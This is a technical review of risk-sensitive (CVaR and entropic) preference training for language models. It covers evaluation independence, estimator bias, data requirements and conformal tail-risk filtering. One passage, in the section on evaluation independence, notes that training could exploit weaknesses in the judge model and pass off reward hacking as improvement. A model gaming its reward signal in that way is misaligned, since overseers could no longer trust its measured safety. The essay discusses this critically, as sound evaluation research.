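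The average win rate clearly rose relative to the single-sample baseline. The paper doesn't tabulate average win rates, but it gives the ratio of the worst-quarter result to the average for each model. On random prompts, the ratio was 55.6% for the IPO baseline and 61.9% for $\lambda = 10$, and the worst-quarter result improved by 6.6 points. These figures are consistent only if the average also rose. For example, if the baseline won 60% on average, the $\lambda = 10$ model won about 64.5%. A model that improves everywhere also improves in its tail, so part of the worst-quarter gain reflects general improvement.

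The results also depend heavily on the baseline. The paper's plots include a public version of EGPO, an earlier extragradient method without risk. It scored 4.8 on the worst 12.5% of random prompts, but when Horwitz and colleagues retrained the method, it scored 27.9. That difference is more than twice the lead of the best risk-trained model over its single-sample baseline. The paper also reports that risk-trained models are three to five times less variable than EGPO from one response to the next, but this comparison uses the weaker public version. The eight-sample baselines were in between.

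Risk-trained IPO models also moved slightly further from the starting model than those trained on the mean, as in the three-response example. Comparing models with matched KL divergence as well as the same number of opponents would show whether the same gains are possible without a risk measure.

### How independent is the evaluation?

PairJudge was used both to train the models and to evaluate them. If it has a weakness, such as a preference for a particular style of refusal, training will exploit it, and the evaluation will count the result as an improvement. This problem also applies to the models trained on the mean, but it may not affect them equally, because the risk-trained models drifted further.

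The Beaver cost model is a better check, because the researchers used it only for evaluation. But it was built on PKU data, and PairJudge learned partly from the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. If those labels are wrong about some kind of response, both models may have learned the same mistake. Horwitz and colleagues argue that reward hacking would show up as lower scores under an unfamiliar preference model, but that holds only for errors that the two models don't share. Ratings from people, or from a safety model trained on unrelated data, would be a stronger test.

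A policy can also have a low win rate on a prompt without producing anything harmful. If the prompt is innocuous and both responses are safe, the cost model may give them almost equal scores, and the policy can lose on a trivial difference. This may explain why the worst prompts in the random stratum have much lower win rates than those in the highest-severity stratum (27.1 against 57.2 for the IPO baseline), where the weaker opponents often give unsafe answers. The paper measures performance only by win rates, which don't show how often any model produced something dangerous.

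### The argument from consistency

Horwitz and colleagues rely most on the pattern across strata. The model trained at $\lambda = 10$ had the best worst-quarter result on three of the four strata, with an average rank of 1.2. CVaR training at 0.25 came next, with an average rank of 2.5. A model that had improved its worst results by learning to handle one kind of difficult prompt would have done well on one stratum and badly on the others. In a breakdown of the highest-severity prompts into 17 categories of harm, the risk-trained models were generally more consistent than the eight-sample baselines, and no single category accounted for the difference.

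This is a reasonable argument, and it's better evidence than the 10-point lead. The strata are hard for different reasons, so a result that came from a few lucky prompts would be unlikely to recur in all of them. The result is more interesting because the training objective covered risk over opponents while the test was over prompts, and nothing in the theory guarantees that protection against strong opponents carries over to difficult prompts.

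However, the risk-trained runs had another advantage on these strata because their sampler put at least four examples from each severity group in every batch of 64. If high-severity prompts made up 2% of the data, for instance, an ordinary batch would contain only one or two. The paper lists the sampler and the way losses are combined as the two differences between methods. A model trained on the mean with the same sampler might also do better on severe prompts, so the pattern across strata can't be credited to the risk objective alone.

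The agreement between different measures is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The worst-eighth result, the worst-quarter result, the ratio to the average and the ranking all come from the same win rates, as judged by the same two models. Results from the different strata are more independent of one another, but a policy that had learned to score well with PairJudge would also improve on all four strata.

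The missing comparison would be easy to run. It needs one model trained on the mean and one trained on a risk-sensitive objective, both with eight opponents, the balanced sampler and the same final KL divergence. Each policy in the original experiment was trained on a single GPU, and the code is public. Most of the effort would go into evaluation. If the reported ranges mainly reflect the choice of prompts, about 2,500 prompts per stratum would reduce an uncertainty of 10 points to 2.

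## Can a tail be estimated from a training batch?

An evaluation can estimate the tail from thousands of prompts, but each training step has to estimate it from one batch. With a batch of 64 and $a = 0.125$, CVaR computes the gradient from only the eight worst examples. If gradients vary as much inside the tail as outside it, the average of eight has about 2.8 times the standard error of the average of 64. Matching the precision of the 64-example average would take a batch of 512.

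Entropic risk keeps every example but gives most of them little weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally noisy average. For a batch of 64 drawn from the ten invented losses used earlier, it is about 23 at $\lambda = 1$ and 8 at $\lambda = 2$.

A small stratum may be absent from the batch. If it makes up 2% of the data, a random batch of 64 misses it 27% of the time. The figure is 53% for a stratum of 1% and 94% for one of 0.1%.

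Horwitz and colleagues prevented this with a balanced sampler that puts at least four examples from each severity group in every batch. They also kept a running average of each group's loss, giving 90% of the weight to the old value and 10% to the new batch. If losses change slowly, the running average is about as precise as an average over 19 batches, or 76 examples at four per batch. After a sudden change, it takes about seven batches to move halfway to the new loss. The minimum of four also changes the objective unless the loss corrects for it, because four examples in a batch of 64 give a 2% group about three times its share of the weight.

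### Why small samples make the tail look milder

The usual way to estimate a risk measure is to apply its formula to the sample as if the sample were the whole distribution. This plug-in estimate is too low on average for both CVaR and entropic risk, and unlike noise, that bias does not average out over many steps.

For entropic risk, Sadana and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is below the logarithm of the average. To see how large the error is, let $G = e^{\lambda L}$ and let $\bar G$ be its mean over $m$ samples. Expanding the logarithm around the true mean gives

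$$\log\bar G \approx \log\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\bar G-\mathbb{E}[G]}{\mathbb{E}[G]} - \frac{(\bar G-\mathbb{E}[G])^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[G]^2}.$$

The middle term averages zero, and the squared deviation averages $\mathrm{Var}(G)/m$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Ent}}_\lambda\big] \approx \mathrm{Ent}_\lambda - \frac{1}{2\lambda m}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{\lambda L})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda L}]^2}.$$

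Doubling the sample therefore halves the shortfall, once the sample is large enough for the expansion to be accurate. To see how large that is, suppose the loss equals 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, and each estimate uses eight sampled losses.

| $\lambda$ | True entropic risk | Average estimate | Actual shortfall | Shortfall from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
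| 5 | 0.551 | 0.366 | 0.185 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.466 | 0.304 | 0.056 |

The formula works well at $\lambda = 1$ and badly at $\lambda = 10$. About 43% of eight-sample batches contain no failure, so their estimate is zero for any $\lambda$.

Larger samples don't always help much. Sadana and colleagues simulated an insurer at several levels of risk aversion, with losses that follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4. At the higher levels, the plug-in estimate was still significantly too low with 500 samples. At the highest level, $\lambda = 2$, the true risk is 3.27, but the formula above predicts a shortfall of about 100,000. The expansion is useless there because the exponential of the loss has a heavy tail and therefore an enormous variance.

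A batch estimate of CVaR is biased when the threshold is chosen using the same batch. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives CVaR as the minimum over $\zeta$ of $\zeta + \frac1a\mathbb{E}[(L-\zeta)_+]$. If $\zeta$ is fixed in advance, the batch average of this expression is unbiased, and so is its gradient with respect to the policy. If $\zeta$ is instead chosen to minimise the batch average, the result is no higher than at any fixed threshold, so its expected value cannot exceed the true CVaR.

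In the same example with $a = 0.125$, the true CVaR is $0.1/0.125 = 0.8$, and the correct threshold is 0.

| Failures among eight samples | Probability | Estimate, threshold fitted to the batch | Estimate, threshold fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 4% | 1 | 3 or more |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Estimates with the fixed threshold are right on average, but individual ones can exceed 1, the largest possible loss. Their standard deviation is 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the fitted threshold. Estimates with the fitted threshold average 0.75 with 64 samples and almost exactly 0.80 with 512.

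CVaR computed on a batch is biased downward. Horwitz and colleagues state that the Rockafellar–Uryasev form of CVaR is unbiased, but they hold the threshold fixed in their argument. In another lemma, they derive an upward bias for coherent risk measures such as CVaR, but they assume that the adversary's weights can average more than one on the sample, which is not allowed when CVaR is computed on a batch.

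Fitting the threshold to a batch also changes which cases the policy trains on. If a developer takes the worst one of every eight examples, about a third of the training weight goes to cases outside the true worst eighth of the data. Taking the worst eight of 64 reduces that share to 13%. A program that processes a batch in smaller pieces to save memory should therefore select the tail from the whole batch, not from each piece.

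The same problem affects risk over opponents. With eight sampled opponents and $a = 0.125$, the tail is a single opponent. Suppose one response always loses to 10% of opponents and always beats the others, while a second response has an even chance against every opponent. Their true CVaRs are 0.8 and 0.5, but their estimates average 0.57 and 0.50. The second estimate is unbiased because that response's losses don't vary. With $\beta = 0.1$, the true gap would multiply the odds of the second response by 20, but the estimated gap only doubles them. The bias therefore favours responses with rare bad outcomes, which the risk measure is meant to penalise.

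### Tracking the threshold and the bias

One remedy for CVaR is to carry the threshold over from batch to batch. After each batch, the training program updates it by

$$\zeta \leftarrow \zeta + s\left(\frac{\text{share of losses above }\zeta}{a}-1\right),$$

where $s$ is a small step size. With a batch of 64 and $a = 0.125$, eight losses above the threshold leave it unchanged. Twelve raise it by $0.5s$ and four lower it by $0.5s$. Because the threshold comes from earlier batches, the policy's gradient is unbiased for the expression at that threshold. If the threshold is out of date, training still minimises an upper limit on CVaR. A threshold that lags behind an improving policy will be too high, though, and few examples will then contribute to the gradient. This remedy suits a tail over prompts or pairs, which needs only one threshold. A tail over opponents needs a separate threshold for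 every response, which is much harder to track.

Larger batches reduce noise and bias. Under CVaR, they also take less compute than their size suggests, because only examples in the tail need a backward pass, the step that computes gradients. A developer can compute the losses of 512 examples and backpropagate through only the 64 with the highest losses. A gradual risk schedule, like the one in RA-RLHF, also helps early in training, when the tail fraction is still large.

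Computing entropic risk can also cause numerical overflow. At $\lambda = 200$, a setting from the KLDPO tests, a loss of 4 requires computing $e^{800}$, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic. Subtracting the largest loss before exponentiating and adding it back after the logarithm prevents the overflow without changing the result, because entropic risk is translation invariant. It does not reduce the estimator's variance.

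Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, faced both problems in control tasks, where an agent learns to predict exponentiated rewards. On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, direct training reached an optimal policy at only one of four risk settings. Training reached an optimal policy at all four when they worked with logarithms and normalised and clipped the gradients. However, clipping limits the influence of the largest losses, which is a drawback for a risk-averse objective.

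Horwitz and colleagues propose estimating the bias and subtracting it. Their method stores a running estimate $\xi$ of the bias alongside the policy. Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample $m$ opponents and compute the plug-in gradient.
2. Subtract $\xi$ from that gradient and update the policy with a small step. The extragradient version does this twice.
3. Estimate the current bias from the same samples, using the $1/m$ formula derived above.
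4. Move $\xi$ towards this new estimate with a larger step.

The difference in step sizes lets $\xi$ track the policy's bias, which changes as the policy learns. Averaging over rounds also smooths the noise in the individual bias estimates. The method needs no additional samples.

The test used a small synthetic game with entropic risk rather than a language model. With 15 samples per step, the squared error of ordinary extragradient levelled off at about $10^{-4}$, while the version with the tracker reached about $2\times10^{-6}$. The advantage had almost disappeared by 130 samples, and at 500 the tracker version did slightly worse because the tracker's own noise outweighed the bias it removed. Even the larger error corresponds to a change of only roughly 1% in the odds, since its square root is 0.01 and the parameters are log probabilities up to a constant.

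The correction is also only as accurate as the $1/m$ formula. In the example with a 10% failure rate and eight samples, it would recover most of the shortfall at $\lambda = 1$, but only about 0.02 of a shortfall of 0.30 at $\lambda = 10$. Sadana and colleagues explain that resampling the data doesn't solve this either, because resampling cannot produce extreme cases that the sample lacks. They instead fit a distribution with a separate component for the tail, simulate small samples from it, and measure how far too low the plug-in estimate is on those samples. This requires an assumption about the tail, as any method does when the sample contains no tail cases.

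In the theory, $\xi$ has one entry for each possible response. A language model has far too many possible responses to keep an entry for each, so using the tracker in fine-tuning would require an approximation that nobody has yet tested in this setting.

### How much data the theory asks for

Small batches are a problem within each step, but the whole dataset may also be too small. Horwitz and colleagues bound the error of a policy computed from $n$ recorded comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

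$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_n) \le \frac{K\,C\,\log(|\mathcal Y|/\delta)}{(\beta-2\Lambda)^2\,n},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the exact equilibrium, $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses and $\Lambda$ is the risk distortion from the convergence condition. The factor $C$ is the direct cost of the risk measure. It is $1/a^2$ for CVaR and $e^{4\lambda}$ for entropic risk.

| Risk measure | $C$ |
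|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| CVaR, $a = 0.25$ | 16 |
| CVaR, $a = 0.125$ | 64 |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 7.4 |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 1$ | 55 |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 5$ | 490 million |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 10$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

The experiments set the entropic risk parameter $\tau$ to 5 and 10. The paper's formulas put $\tau$ inside the exponent, as $-\frac1\tau\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\tau P}]$, so $\tau$ is the same as $\lambda$. The last two rows therefore apply, and the bound is not useful for these runs because no preference dataset is nearly large enough. If the code used $1/\tau$ instead, $\lambda$ would be 0.2 or 0.1 and $C$ would be at most 2.2. No opponent could then have more than 1.22 times the weight of an equally common one, and training would hardly differ from training on the mean.

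Horwitz and colleagues conclude that risk sensitivity adds no sample-complexity bottleneck. They are right about the rate, since the error still shrinks as $1/n$, but the constants matter more in practice. $K$ also contains a factor of up to $|\mathcal Y|^3$, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $|\mathcal Y|$ is already 10 billion for two-token responses.

The CVaR constant is probably too pessimistic. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and $\zeta$ is the VaR, $(L-\zeta)_+$ is positive in at most a fraction $a$ of cases, so its variance is at most $a(1-a)$ for $a$ up to one half. The CVaR estimate divides this term by $a$, so its variance is at most $(1-a)/a$ per sample, which is 7 at $a = 0.125$. The variance of the losses themselves is at most 0.25. The worst case for CVaR at $a = 0.125$ should therefore need about 28 times as much data as the worst case for the mean to reach the same precision,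 not 64 times. The difference is larger for smaller tails because the variance grows roughly as $1/a$, not $1/a^2$.

The amount of training data also limits how well a good tail score carries over to new prompts. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) bound the expected gap between training and validation scores for measures such as CVaR, with the threshold refitted on each set. Their bound depends on how much the model's predictions reveal about which examples it trained on, and on how much one example can change the score. Replacing one of $n$ losses between 0 and 1 can change their mean by up to $1/n$ and their CVaR by up to $1/(an)$, so at $a = 0.125$ the bound is eight times as large for CVaR as for the mean.

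### How many test prompts does a tail score need?

Evaluation is easier than training because it has to estimate only one number and can use all the test prompts at once. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simple standard error for the CVaR of $n$ losses:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{a\sqrt n}\;\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(L_i,\zeta)\big),$$

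where $\zeta$ is the estimated VaR. One raises every loss below the threshold to the threshold, takes the standard deviation and divides by $a\sqrt n$. The result includes both the spread of losses within the tail and the uncertainty about how many cases belong there.

Suppose losses in the tail average 0.1 above the threshold and have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 prompts and $a = 0.125$, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is 0.039, or about 4 percentage points if the losses are loss rates. Reducing it to one percentage point takes the following numbers of prompts.

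| Tail fraction | Test prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 700 |
| 12.5% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 1% | 19,900 |

So a 100-prompt evaluation can detect a large change in the worst eighth but cannot reliably rank policies that differ by two or three points. The formula uses a normal approximation, which requires a reasonable number of prompts in the tail.

Noise within each prompt can make a tail appear where none exists. Suppose a policy wins exactly half of its comparisons on every prompt, and the evaluation makes 32 independent comparisons per prompt. The measured win rates will have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the worst 12.5% of prompts will appear to have an average win rate of 35%. A policy whose responses vary less will look better on this test even if its average on hard prompts is the same. This matters for the preference-game results because the risk-trained models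 varied less from one response to the next than the models trained on the mean.

An evaluator can avoid this effect by splitting the responses to each prompt into two halves, using one half to find the worst prompts and the other to compute their score. In the example, the second half would correctly give 50%. When prompts differ in difficulty, this estimate will somewhat understate how bad the tail is, because noise puts some of the wrong prompts in it.

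The evaluator can estimate uncertainty intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test prompts with replacement and recomputing the threshold and tail score each time. Keeping each prompt together with all its responses preserves the correlation between those responses. To compare two policies, the evaluator can use the same resampled prompts for both and compute an interval for their difference, which is usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest. The evaluator should report how many prompts were in the tail and use test prompts different from those used to choose $a$ or $\lambda$.

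The bootstrap doesn't work when the test contains no failures, because no resample will contain any either. With 100 independent prompts and no harmful response, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. If harm counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the measured CVaR at $a = 0.01$ would be 0, even though the true value could be 1.

### Conformal tail-risk control

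A developer who needs a limit on tail risk can also set one after training. The method of Chen and colleagues leaves the model unchanged and filters its responses with an automatic score, such as a toxicity classifier's. Human ratings determine how strict the filter has to be:

1. Collect a sample of prompts, generate several responses to each, and have people rate every response for harm.
2. For a given cutoff, keep only the responses whose automatic score is below it.
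3. Record the worst human rating among the responses kept for each prompt, or zero if none remain.
4. Compute the CVaR of these ratings and add a safety margin of $z$ standard errors, where $z = 1.64$ for 95% confidence.
5. Choose the loosest cutoff for which this upper limit, and the limit at every stricter cutoff, is within the target.

If the target is 0.30 and a cutoff gives a CVaR of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.303, so the cutoff fails. A stricter cutoff with a CVaR of 0.25 and the same standard error passes. In use, the system generates several responses, discards those above the chosen cutoff and returns any of the rest. If none remain, it declines to answer.

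The guarantee holds even if the automatic score doesn't match human judgments. If the match is poor, the cutoff is stricter, so the system has to generate more responses or refuse more often. The method treats every refusal as harmless, which is a serious limitation if people depend on getting an answer.

Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as valid for finite samples, but the theorem for this version holds only as the number of rated prompts approaches infinity. Their more conservative version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one. With 100 prompts, the inequality allows an error of 0.136 in the cumulative probabilities at 95% confidence. This is larger than the whole tail for CVaR at $a = 0.1$, so every rating in the tail could be the worst possible and the resulting bound is useless. With 1,000 prompts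 the error is 0.043, and the bound still assigns the worst possible rating to 43% of the tail.

The guarantee applies to new prompts from the same population as the rated ones. As with CVaR in training, it extends to any group that makes up at least a fraction $a$ of that population. Fine-tuning the model again changes its responses, so people have to rate a new sample.
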